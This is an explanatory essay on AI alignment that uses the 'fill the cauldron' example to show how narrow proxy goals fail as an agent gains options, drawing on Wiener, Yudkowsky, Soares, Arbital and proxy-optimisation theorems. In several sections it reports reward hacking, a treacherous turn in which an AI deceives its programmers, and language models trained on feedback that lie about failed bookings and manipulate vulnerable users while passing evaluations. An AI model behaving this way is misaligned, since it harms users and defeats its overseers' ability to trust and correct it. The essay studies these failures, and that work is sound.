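# Specifying the goal "fill the cauldron": why a simple goal fails when the agent has more options

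## The cauldron example and the ideas it uses

"Fill the cauldron" is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. An owner builds an agent (anything that picks actions to bring about a result) whose only goal is for one particular cauldron to be full of water. An agent that can do little else fills the cauldron as the owner wanted, but a more capable agent with the same goal floods the workshop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented the example at Stanford University in May 2016. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, published his own version in April 2017.

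Yudkowsky deliberately chose a small task to contrast it with Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. There is always some tiny chance that somebody, somewhere, will come to harm, so a machine that obeyed that law would have to manage everything within its reach. Filling one cauldron looks harmless by comparison. If this goal also goes wrong, then choosing a modest goal is not enough to prevent harm.

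### The story

The example comes from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a segment of Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940). Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water for him. The broom carries water until the cauldron is full and then keeps going, so the water overflows. When Mickey tries to stop it, he ends up with many brooms, all fetching water.

The film is based on a poem by Goethe, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener retells in his book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). In Wiener's retelling, a sorcerer goes out and leaves his young servant to fill the water barrel. The lazy boy uses a half-remembered spell to make a broom do the work, but he can't recall the words that stop it. He is close to drowning when the sorcerer comes home and speaks them. Wiener had already used the poem in print in 1960.

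*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*, had earlier used the fable for two different warnings. The first was about speed. A machine may work faster than its owners can follow, so that they learn too late that they should have switched it off. Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to look up the stopping charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. The industrial counterpart is a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

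Wiener also warns about literal-mindedness. He groups the apprentice with the genie of the *Arabian Nights* and with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concludes that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

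By 1964 literal-mindedness had become the main lesson. Wiener writes that magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expects the same of machines that learn. His example is a machine that plays a war game. It will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the programmers have included survival in the definition of victory. Yudkowsky and Soares would make nearly the same complaint about the broom half a century later.

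The broom's goal in the two talks differs from its goal in Goethe's poem, though. In the poem, the boy orders the broom to fetch water, a task with no natural end, and he lacks a command to stop it. The broom in the talks has a goal with an apparent end, a full cauldron, and gets no extra reward for each bucket. The claim that such an agent would keep pouring needs an argument, which the film cannot provide. Yudkowsky acknowledged on stage that appealing to *Fantasia* was arguing from fictional evidence, but he maintained that the flood was a plausible result of the goal.

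### The two talks

Yudkowsky spoke in Stanford's Symbolic Systems Distinguished Speaker series on 5 May 2016, according to the notes Yudkowsky (2016) posted alongside the talk. An abridged transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016), followed on 28 December. Between those dates, Yudkowsky gave a talk on the same themes, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (2016), at a New York University conference on the ethics of AI. Soares's slides have the same title as the New York talk and credit Yudkowsky as their source. Soares presented the material at Google in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017).

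Soares told the magazine *Nautilus* that *Fantasia* is a much better illustration of AI going wrong than the Terminator films, because the broom fulfils its task too well rather than acquiring a will of its own. In his talk, he asks the audience to imagine that Mickey has written a computer program and that the broom executes it. Everything the broom does then follows from what Mickey wrote, which can be examined line by line.

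Mickey starts with a scoring rule. Economists and decision theorists call such a rule a utility function: it gives every outcome a number, and outcomes that are preferable get higher numbers. Soares's version reads:

```
U_broom =   1   if the cauldron is full
            0   if the cauldron is empty
```

Yudkowsky's U_robot is the same function under another name. It is a narrow utility function, meaning it depends on only one fact about the world, whether the cauldron is full. Any two outcomes with a full cauldron therefore get the same score, whatever has happened to the room.

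Actions rarely have certain results (a bucket may spill, a cauldron may leak), so the program scores each action by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If carrying one more bucket leaves the cauldron full with probability 0.95, its expected utility under U_broom is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Because the only scores are 1 and 0, an action's expected utility under U_broom always equals the probability that the cauldron ends up full, so Mickey's program scores actions by this probability even though he asked for a full cauldron.

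The last part of the program is the choice. Soares writes A for the set of available actions and a for any one of them. The program takes an action, predicts what would follow, computes the expected score, does the same for other actions, and outputs one that scores high:

```
sorta-argmax over a in A of  E[ U_broom | a ]
```

E[U_broom | a] is the expected utility of U_broom given action a, and "argmax" means the input that makes a quantity largest. Yudkowsky's Stanford slides, *AI Alignment* (2016), use a plain argmax. In MIRI's transcript of the Google talk, Soares explains that he says "sorta" because there may be no time to evaluate every action, so a realistic agent picks the best one it can find with its resources.

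That small word affects what counts as an option. An agent's options are the actions or plans it can both find and carry out, so an action that the broom could physically perform but that its search never finds doesn't count. Soares adds that accurate prediction and clever search are basically the whole problem of AI, and the formula doesn't specify how to do either. Two brooms can run the same line with the same U_broom and behave quite differently because one has more "capability", which in the cauldron example means that it predicts better, searches further or has more means of acting.

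Against the broom's function Soares sets the owner's:

```
U_human =   1            if the cauldron is full
            0            if the cauldron is empty
          -10            if the workshop floods
           +0.2          if it's funny
           -1,000,000    if someone dies
           ... and a whole lot more
```

Several lines can hold at once, so it makes sense to add their values, even though the layout looks like a list of alternatives. A full cauldron in a flooded workshop scores 1 − 10 = −9, or −8.8 if the scene is also funny.

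Nobody measured these numbers, and they only set rough trade-offs. A flood is ten times as bad as a full cauldron is good. Yudkowsky's slides score a death at −1000, while Soares's score it at −1,000,000. Taken literally, −1000 means that a full cauldron is worth any risk of killing someone below one in a thousand, which would be strange for an owner to accept. Yudkowsky said in passing that the number should probably be somewhat larger. With Soares's figure, the break-even risk falls to one in a million.

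MIRI's transcript of the Stanford talk lists the flood as "10 points" and a death as "1,000 points", without minus signs, which makes both outcomes look desirable. The slides include both minus signs, so the omission is an error in the transcript.

U_broom is a proxy for U_human, meaning a measure that an agent optimises in place of what its owner really wants. People use proxies constantly, usually without bad results. Yudkowsky describes this one as a slice through the owner's utility function, which is fair because the broom's two lines are correct but incomplete: they are also the first two lines of U_human.

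### Why assume a utility function

The cauldron example assumes that an advanced agent has a utility function, which is not obvious. Yudkowsky addresses this at the start of his talk. Suppose someone prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. They would always prefer to be in another city, so they would keep paying taxi fares to travel in a circle until their money ran out. Anyone who avoids this has preferences that follow a consistent order, which is a first step toward having a utility function.

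A second case, the Allais paradox, extends this to preferences about risk. Most people would take $1 million for certain over a 90% chance of $5 million. Most would also take a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of bets is the first pair preceded by a coin flip, where you play on heads and get nothing on tails. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires U($1M) > 0.9 × U($5M). The second requires 0.45 × U($5M) > 0.5 × U($1M), and doubling both sides gives the opposite inequality, so no utility function fits both choices.

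The inconsistency can also cost you money. In one example, a switch decides which of the two bets you will play, and it is set to the certain million. Before the coin flip, you pay a penny to move it to the $5 million bet. The coin comes up heads, and you pay another penny to move it back. You have lost two cents, and the switch is where it started. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent free of such self-defeating behaviour will act as if it had a utility function and consistent probabilities. In his notes, he calls these arguments standard and refers readers to a textbook by Poole and Mackworth.

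The argument describes how an agent must behave to prevent anyone from draining its money in this way. It does not establish whether any given machine meets that standard, and human beings do not meet it. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky grants that people are wildly inconsistent and that "we don't really have utility functions", and asks his audience to imagine for a moment that we did. U_human therefore stands for an idealised account of the owner's concerns, one that is complete and consistent.

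This weakens the cauldron argument only a little where the owner is concerned. The argument relies on just a few comparisons that nobody would dispute, such as that a full cauldron in a dry workshop is better than a full cauldron in a flooded one. The assumption about the broom matters more, because the argument requires an agent that picks among its options by their score.

### What goes wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares find two faults in Mickey's program. First, U_broom omits nearly everything the owner cares about besides a full cauldron, including the flood and the deaths. Second, the program never finishes maximising the probability that the cauldron is full, because some further action can always raise it slightly, say from 99.9% to 99.99%.

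The faults make each other worse. In MIRI's transcript, Soares says that open-ended maximising turns even a small error in the scoring rule into a large one. Both speakers also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the omitted terms. Russell says that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and the owner may care about one of those. Yudkowsky's notes reproduce a fuller version of the passage, in which Russell writes that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want" and names the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie and King Midas.

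Yudkowsky says the narrow function U_broom "might not be that much of a problem" if the robot had only two options, cauldron full and cauldron empty. Both U_broom and the owner's own function rank full above empty, so the robot would pick what the owner would have picked, even though U_broom leaves out floods and deaths. The trouble starts when the robot is advanced enough to have more options, such as pouring bucket after bucket into a cauldron that is already full. The action that scores highest under U_broom can then be one that the owner would rank very low.

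Yudkowsky's slides call the general form of this problem a "context disaster". The best option by some criterion is beneficial while the AI has few options, but once the AI becomes smarter and has more, the best option by the same criterion is harmful. Wiener described a version of this in 1964, writing that a partial and inadequate view of human purpose had been fairly harmless in the past only because technical limitations kept people from doing much with it.

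An agent can gain options without new equipment. Yudkowsky points out in MIRI's transcript that an upgraded system may have the same motors as before but be able to forecast the effects of subtler plans. An owner who checks the goal against a list of what the broom can physically do could therefore miss the new options.

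## Write the goal, list the options and compare the choices

An owner can check a goal such as U_broom on paper before building anything. They list the options the agent might have, calculate the expected utility of each under U_broom and U_human, and see whether the same option scores highest under both.

The table scores four options this way. The probabilities are illustrative. The penalties, −10 for a flood and −1,000,000 for a death, are Soares's. The sums omit the small bonus for a funny outcome.

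| Option | Chance of a full cauldron | Other results | Expected U_broom | Expected U_human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: do nothing | 0% | none | 0 | 0 |
| B: fill the cauldron and stop | 99% | none | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| C: keep pouring | 99.9% | certain flood | 0.999 | −9.001 |
| D: keep pouring and bar the door | 99.99% | certain flood, 0.1% chance of a death | 0.9999 | −1,009.0001 |

Barring the door stops anyone from coming in and interrupting the pouring, but it adds a small risk that someone drowns. D's score for the owner is 0.9999 − 10 − (0.001 × 1,000,000).

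B is the option the owner had in mind when writing the goal. If the broom has only A and B, both functions rank B first and nobody would notice that U_broom is incomplete. If C is added, the broom switches to it. The broom's score rises by 0.009 while the owner's falls by 9.991, about 1,100 times as much. Adding D raises the broom's score by another 0.0009 and lowers the owner's by about 1,000 more.

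Different penalties would hardly change this. The owner would agree with the broom on C only if the penalty for a flood were below 0.009, less than a hundredth of the value of a full cauldron. With Yudkowsky's −1,000 for a death, D scores −10.0001 and is still the worst option. The result does depend on extra pouring making a full cauldron at least slightly more likely. In MIRI's transcript of the Google talk, Soares suggests that it could, because the cauldron may have a leak or "fullness" may require water slightly above the brim. If the broom were certain that neither applied, it would gain nothing from C.

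Assuming certainty also helps to separate the two faults in Mickey's program. If B, C and D were all certain to fill the cauldron, each would score exactly 1 under U_broom, and the program would use whatever rule it has for ties, perhaps taking the first option it finds. Leaving floods out of U_broom makes the broom indifferent to them, but doesn't make it prefer them.

With the uncertainty restored and U_human in place of U_broom, the broom picks B, because a flood lowers its score by far more than 0.009. It still maximises, and it will still take any increase in the probability of a full cauldron that doesn't lower its score in some other way. C wins only when both faults are present. Floods don't lower the score under U_broom, so a gain of 0.009 is enough to break the tie. A gain of one in a billion would also be enough, because an argmax depends only on which score is highest.

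### More options can also help

Extra options don't always make things worse. Suppose the broom finds a float valve, the device that shuts off the water in a toilet cistern once the level is high enough. Call this option E. If it fills the cauldron with 99.95% probability and floods nothing, it scores 0.9995 under both functions.

| Options the broom can find and carry out | Broom's choice | Owner's choice | Owner's score for the broom's choice |
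| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | B | B | 0.99 |
| A, B, C | C | B | −9.001 |
| A, B, C, E | E | E | 0.9995 |
| A, B, C, D, E | D | E | −1,009.0001 |

Adding an option can't lower the best available U_broom score, because the old options remain, but it can raise or lower the owner's score. There are theorems about when an incomplete goal is safe, but these few rows are enough to show that more options don't always do harm.

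U_broom was the same at every stage. The broom chose E only because it scored 0.0005 higher than C, and if pouring had been 99.96% sure to work, the flood would have continued. Someone who watched the broom flood the workshop and then find the valve might well conclude, wrongly, that the extra capability had fixed the problem.

### Options that nobody listed

The comparison covers only the options that somebody has thought of. *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes what happens when the list is too short.

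A programmer considers a set of options and finds that one of them, B, has the highest expected U. The programmer also judges B to be good by V, the wiki's letter for what people really value, and concludes that an agent maximising U will do B and is worth building. But the agent searches a set that includes both B and an attainable option the programmer never considered, which has a higher expected U and a much lower V. In the cauldron example, U is U_broom, V is U_human, the programmer's set is {A, B} and the agent's is {A, B, C}.

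Arbital illustrates this with a talk that Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gain in compressing the data from its senses, and he expected this to motivate science and art. In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could score higher, without learning anything about the universe, by building a device that encrypts long runs of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. The encrypted data looks random, so the AI can't compress it until it has the key. The data then shrinks to almost nothing, which counts as a huge gain, and the device can start again with a new key.

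Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* offers several speculative guesses about why a capable researcher would miss such an option. One is that people search for plans they would like themselves, so someone trying to open a stuck jar doesn't think of dynamite. Arbital raises the fair objection that chess players do find the moves their opponents would most like to play. It answers that taking the other side's perspective may be a separate mental step, which people skip for a machine they feel warmly about.

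Another guess, more useful to someone checking a goal, is that the programmer makes a mistake in logic. The programmer shows only that B raises U compared with doing nothing. To predict that a maximiser will do B, the programmer also has to show that no other option scores higher. The cauldron's owner would have to rule out every plan with more than a 99% chance of success, including the harmful ones.

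Arbital also reports that people often resist the better-scoring option even after somebody points it out. They may hear it as an attack on the goal itself. But saying that a universe filled with nothing but apple pie has low value does not mean that apple pie is bad. Likewise, an owner can accept that U_broom leads to a flood and still want full cauldrons.

### The smile example

A much-discussed goal of this kind is "make people smile", a simplified version of a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard suggested first building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the more intelligent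 machines had just done. Hibbard warned against reducing the values to a single number, since maximising average happiness might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people.

Arbital's *Context disaster* describes how an AI with the simplified goal of producing smiles behaves as its options grow. While weak, it can make people smile only by doing its work well. Once it controls some simple robots, it discovers tickling, and the programmers patch that out. Later it reads about heroin. Eventually it can turn all the matter within reach into molecule-sized smiley faces. The patch removes only one option, and at every stage the AI prefers the available plan that produces the most smiles.

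Hibbard objected to this kind of criticism for years. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a mailing-list message about the Singularity Institute (MIRI's predecessor), Hibbard (2003) quotes Yudkowsky's claim that drugs or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the goal. Yudkowsky added that the goal would appear to work while the AI was physically unable to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would develop a model of the world that linked happiness to family life, food, shelter, freedom and friends, and would act on that model. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn to distinguish tiny smiley faces from human faces.

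Hibbard is right about the smiley faces, but a person on heroin has a real human face, so a better recogniser removes only some of the bad options. His argument from the world model is stronger, but it concerns what the AI knows. An AI could know exactly what people mean by happiness and still choose by whatever score its designers gave it. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, replied in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) that "capability does not imply motivation". Hibbard said there that any summary of values a human could write down would certainly be inaccurate, which is why he wanted machines to learn them. The two sides therefore disagreed about learned goals but had little disagreement about handwritten ones like U_broom.

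### Before and after a gain in capability

The kind of context disaster that matters most for the broom is the one Arbital calls "more options, more problems", which it defines by three conditions. The value 0 stands for never running the AI. Π1 is the set of plans that the AI can find at an early time t, and Π2 is the wider set at a later time u. Slightly simplified, the conditions are:

```
E[ V | the plan in Π1 with the best U ] > 0    (programmers' estimate, time t)
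E[ V | the plan in Π1 with the best U ] > 0    (AI's estimate, time t)
E[ V | the plan in Π2 with the best U ] < 0    (AI's estimate, time u)
```

With {A, B} as Π1 and {A, B, C} as Π2, the three values are 0.99, 0.99 and −9.001.

Arbital notes that a context disaster has the same structure as an unforeseen maximum, with the AI's options during development in place of the options the programmer considered. The programmers' false confidence comes from having watched a real system behave well, whereas Schmidhuber was reasoning about a machine that nobody had built. A context disaster can also happen with a goal that a system picked up in training and that nobody wrote down.

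If the middle value is negative, the AI already expects its plan to turn out badly for people, while the programmers still expect it to turn out well. Arbital calls this a treacherous turn, after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. This happens at the heroin stage of the smile story. The AI remembers the patch against tickling, predicts that its programmers would respond to heroin with another patch, and behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it. The broom can fail without deceiving anyone. It does B as long as B is the best plan it can find, and floods the workshop when it finds C.

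### Three ways the list grows

New tools are the easiest to notice. For example, the broom can't bar the door until the owner fits a bar, so the owner can compare the choices again before fitting it.

Better search is harder to notice, because the equipment stays the same. Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced a similar result in language models, with a thumbs-up in place of a smile, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that almost always behaved well. They let it talk to simulated users, retrained it on the conversations that earned a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and repeated the process.

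In one of the paper's settings, a user asks the model to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. Users couldn't see the tool's output, and they tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether they should travel at all. It had the same tools before and after training, which only sampled replies at random and reinforced the ones users liked. Across the settings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Other language models played the users, and the paper concedes that some of its set-ups are unrealistic, so the results are weak evidence of how often real people would reward such replies.

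Changing the setting can have the same effect, even if the broom's tools and search stay the same. Suppose the owner tests the broom in a yard with a good drain. Endless pouring floods nothing there, so C scores 0.999 under both functions and a broom that chooses it looks fine. Indoors, the same pouring can flood the room, and the owner's score for C falls to −9.001. C still scores 0.999 under U_broom, because the broom's goal doesn't penalize flooding.

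*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on this problem. A designer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target on a grid map quickly and prefer dirt to grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, so the designer doesn't think to mention lava. On the test maps, lava covers 5% of the squares, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive through it.

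The paper points out that a reward that penalises lava and a reward that ignores it produce the same behaviour on a map without lava, so nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the designer meant. It proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot considers the other rewards that would have led to similar behaviour in training, and plans for the worst case among them. Robots that did this ran into lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. They also avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. An equally cautious broom might well leave the float valve alone if nobody had used one during testing.

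### Why early tests do not settle it

The philosopher John Danaher formulated the "safety test objection" to fears of AI catastrophe. According to this objection, developers could test an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it, and rigorous tests should ensure that it is safe.

Arbital answers with a comparison to drawing balls from barrels. Random draws from one barrel give statistical guarantees about further draws from that barrel, but not about draws from a different one. This proves little by itself, because a determined sceptic could also treat measurements of the electron's mass before and after 1 January 2017 as draws from different barrels. You need a specific reason to think that the barrels differ. The cauldron example provides one, because U_broom and U_human agree about {A, B} but disagree once C is available.

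The same example shows why more tests of this kind don't help. A broom with U_broom and a broom with U_human will both always choose B from {A, B}. A thousand observations of B are therefore equally likely under either function, so the owner can't use them to work out which function the broom has.

A test that includes C would expose the fault immediately, and the owner could run it somewhere that a flood would do no damage. Engineers make cars safer in roughly this way. They test a design, change it if it fails, and feel fairly confident if it passes. In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety research could work the same way. But such tests don't cover options that nobody has thought of, or options like D that are too dangerous to offer.

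Yudkowsky and Soares concentrate on dangerous options in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you try him out as mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up, and he never had the option of ordering the army to intimidate parliament. Making an AI falsely believe that it has such an option wouldn't solve the problem, they argue, because you would be testing an AI dumb enough to be fooled, and you need to know about one that isn't.

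Tests can also miss a fault that is already active. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users talk to the model as they would to a therapist. In one version, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging something harmful, such as drug use. The model learned to identify these users from cues in the information it had about them and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while it behaved appropriately with everyone else. An evaluator posing as an ordinary user would have seen nothing wrong. The manipulative models also often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

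Danaher complained that this line of argument has "profound epistemic costs", because no amount of evidence seems able to rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky accepts this for one kind of evidence, the short-term results of a strategic agent's outward behaviour. If a stranger is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you, you can't reassure yourself by asking for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, because a con man would hand them over too.

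He suggests looking elsewhere, for instance by logging an AI's thought processes to catch its first intention to hide them. In language models, the closest equivalent is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and Williams and colleagues found a discouraging result there. After they trained models on user feedback, the models' written reasoning was heavily biased towards justifying whatever had earned a high reward, even though the training had not used written reasoning.

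## Check whether an incomplete goal can be safe

An owner who compares options on paper or tests the broom in a yard can still miss an option. No goal much shorter than U_human is safe for every possible set of options, and the proof is short. But an incomplete goal can be safe for some sets, and several theorems help to identify those sets.

### Why no shorter goal is always safe

We can treat each option as a gamble, meaning a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The agent picks the gamble with the highest expected U, and the owner judges that choice by its expected V. U is safe on a set of gambles if every gamble with the highest expected U in the set also has the highest expected V. The condition covers every such gamble because, when several tie, the owner can't count on the agent to pick the right one.

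Now suppose that U is safe on every set of gambles.

1. Some sets contain just two gambles, p and q, so U must be safe on every pair. If the owner prefers p, the agent must prefer p too. A tie under U isn't good enough, because the agent might then pick q.
2. The agent must also share the owner's ties. Suppose the owner is indifferent between p and q but the agent prefers p. Unless the owner is indifferent about everything, some gamble r is better or worse than both in the owner's eyes. If r is better, add a tiny chance of r to q. The owner now prefers the improved q, but the agent still prefers p if the added chance is small enough, which contradicts step 1. If r is worse, add the tiny chance to p instead, and the same contradiction follows.
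3. The agent and the owner therefore rank all gambles alike. Let b be the best outcome and w the worst. For any outcome x, the owner is indifferent between x and some gamble that gives b with probability t and w otherwise, so V(x) = t V(b) + (1 − t) V(w). The agent shares this tie, so U(x) = t U(b) + (1 − t) U(w). Eliminating t gives U(x) = a V(x) + c, where a is positive and both a and c are the same for every outcome.

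U then differs from the owner's function only in scale and zero point, as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius. U_broom fails this condition. It gives a full cauldron 1 whether the workshop is dry or flooded, while U_human gives 1 if it is dry and −9 if it is flooded. No positive a can turn 1 and −9 into the same number.

Penalising floods isn't enough either if the penalty is too small. Suppose the agent's function subtracts 5 points for a flood while the owner's subtracts 10, and one option is certain to fill the cauldron but has a 15% chance of causing a flood. The agent scores this option at 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and prefers it to doing nothing, but the owner scores it at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and would rather have the empty cauldron.

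So a narrower function can be safe only on a restricted option set, such as {A, B} in the earlier tables. The proof doesn't establish how often an unsafe goal will fail or how much the owner will lose.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

Yudkowsky and Soares both quote Stuart Russell's remark that a system will often push the variables its objective ignores to extreme values. Russell (2014) was describing an objective that depends on only k of n variables, in *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to an Edge.org discussion. For the broom, k is 1 and n is the number of things that matter in U_human.

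Russell qualifies his claim with "often" and offers no proof. Leaving floods out of U_broom only makes the broom indifferent to them, so a proof would need to link a wet floor to a full cauldron.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) derives this link from limited resources. In its model, L attributes describe the world, and the owner wants more of each. Increasing any attribute uses more resources, and total use must stay within a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent's proxy includes only J of the attributes (J < L) and rises with each one it includes. The agent changes the world gradually, always within the resource limit, and raises the proxy as high as possible.

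If the world settles down under this process, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would go up because the loss isn't counted in it, so the world would not yet have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use ad revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and each attribute has a minimum of 0.

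| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Designers' utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part-way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the designers' utility rises to 20, the highest the budget allows, and then falls below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting value for every pair of attributes they could put in the proxy.

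The argument depends on all the attributes competing for one budget. In the broom's case, the proxy includes the chance of a full cauldron but leaves out the dryness of the workshop. A float valve that fills the cauldron without wetting the floor avoids competition between the two, at least until the broom finds a wetter method that works slightly better. The agent also needs a use for whatever it frees up, so the model fits the broom only if some doubt about success always remains and a wetter floor always slightly improves the chance of a full cauldron.

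### When the owner ends up worse off

An attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable or gains elsewhere might make up for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem. Under their conditions, for any level of utility, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually brings the owner down to that level or below it, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy mentions and however the agent searches.

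The main condition is a mathematical property called compactness. Roughly, it means that pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either infeasible or bad for the owner. This is typically due to diminishing returns. Each further unit of ad revenue reduces well-being more than the last and is worth no more to the designers, so trading well-being for revenue may be worthwhile at first but eventually does harm.

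The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the owner may still come out ahead if what the proxy leaves out can only fall so far. In his example, the owner cares equally about happiness and beauty, neither can fall below 0, and the proxy is happiness alone. Optimizing the proxy ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. An owner who started with 3 units of each is worse off, but one who started with 2 of each is slightly better off.

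The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. Neth finds that implausible, since a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that is best for the owner, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
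- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state that has it at the floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then leaves the owner worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

An owner can apply both to a written goal. Today's dry workshop and empty cauldron score 0 under U_human, while a flooded workshop with a full cauldron scores −9. Actual Balance therefore holds for floods, and the owner shouldn't leave them out of the goal. If a flood subtracted only half a point, the flooded workshop with a full cauldron would score 0.5. That is better than today's 0 but worse than the 1 for a full cauldron in a dry workshop, so only Minimal Balance would hold.

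Neth's conditions don't need precise numbers either. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, and Minimal Balance needs only the set of best outcomes. But his results, like the theorem they build on, describe the long-run outcome of optimisation, so an owner can't use them to predict how soon the trouble will start.

Neth's other criticism is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only what he calls subset proxies, which omit some attributes entirely. A proxy can also include every attribute but combine them too simply, for instance by adding two together when one matters more. The 5-point flood penalty is a proxy of this second type, so the theorems about omitted attributes don't apply to it.

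### What would make the proxy safe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two changes to their model. In one, the agent could hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then an equal gain for the owner, because nothing else has changed. They admit this is hard, since the agent would have to avoid disturbing a large and unknown set of attributes.

Alternatively, the owner could keep changing the proxy. This fails if the agent may be wasteful, because it might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. The owner's best guarantee would then be to switch it off immediately. If the agent wastes nothing, the owner can do better by choosing the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", roughly the utility the owner gets from each extra unit of budget spent on an attribute.

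In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start that is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is the right one. It stays useful for the first half of the process, until all four attributes reach 5 and all the sensitivities equal 0.1. The designers should stop there, because optimizing the proxy any further is harmful.

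To guarantee an improvement, the owner has to revise the proxy faster than the agent can change the world, and the agent mustn't interfere with the revisions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent also leaves alone any attribute the proxy doesn't mention, the process converges to the best state the budget allows. At each step, the proxy mentions only the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one.

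Neth objects that this removes the reason for using a proxy. The owner has to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters in every state, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He considers a less demanding rule, which is to stop when things start getting worse. That requires the owner to notice the decline, which may show up late or have some other cause, and it requires an agent that lets the owner switch it off.

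### Goals that never reverse the owner's ranking

Another test, which doesn't use a budget, is whether a proxy ever ranks two courses of action in the wrong order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) applies this test to agents that learn from a reward. Such an agent follows a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Two rewards are "hackable" on a set of policies if some policy in the set scores higher than another under the first reward but lower under the second. Otherwise, the rewards are "unhackable".

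One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. Their rule of thumb is that you can leave details out as long as all of them together matter less than any single thing you include. U_broom is far from meeting this, because it leaves out a flood, which matters ten times as much as the full cauldron it includes.

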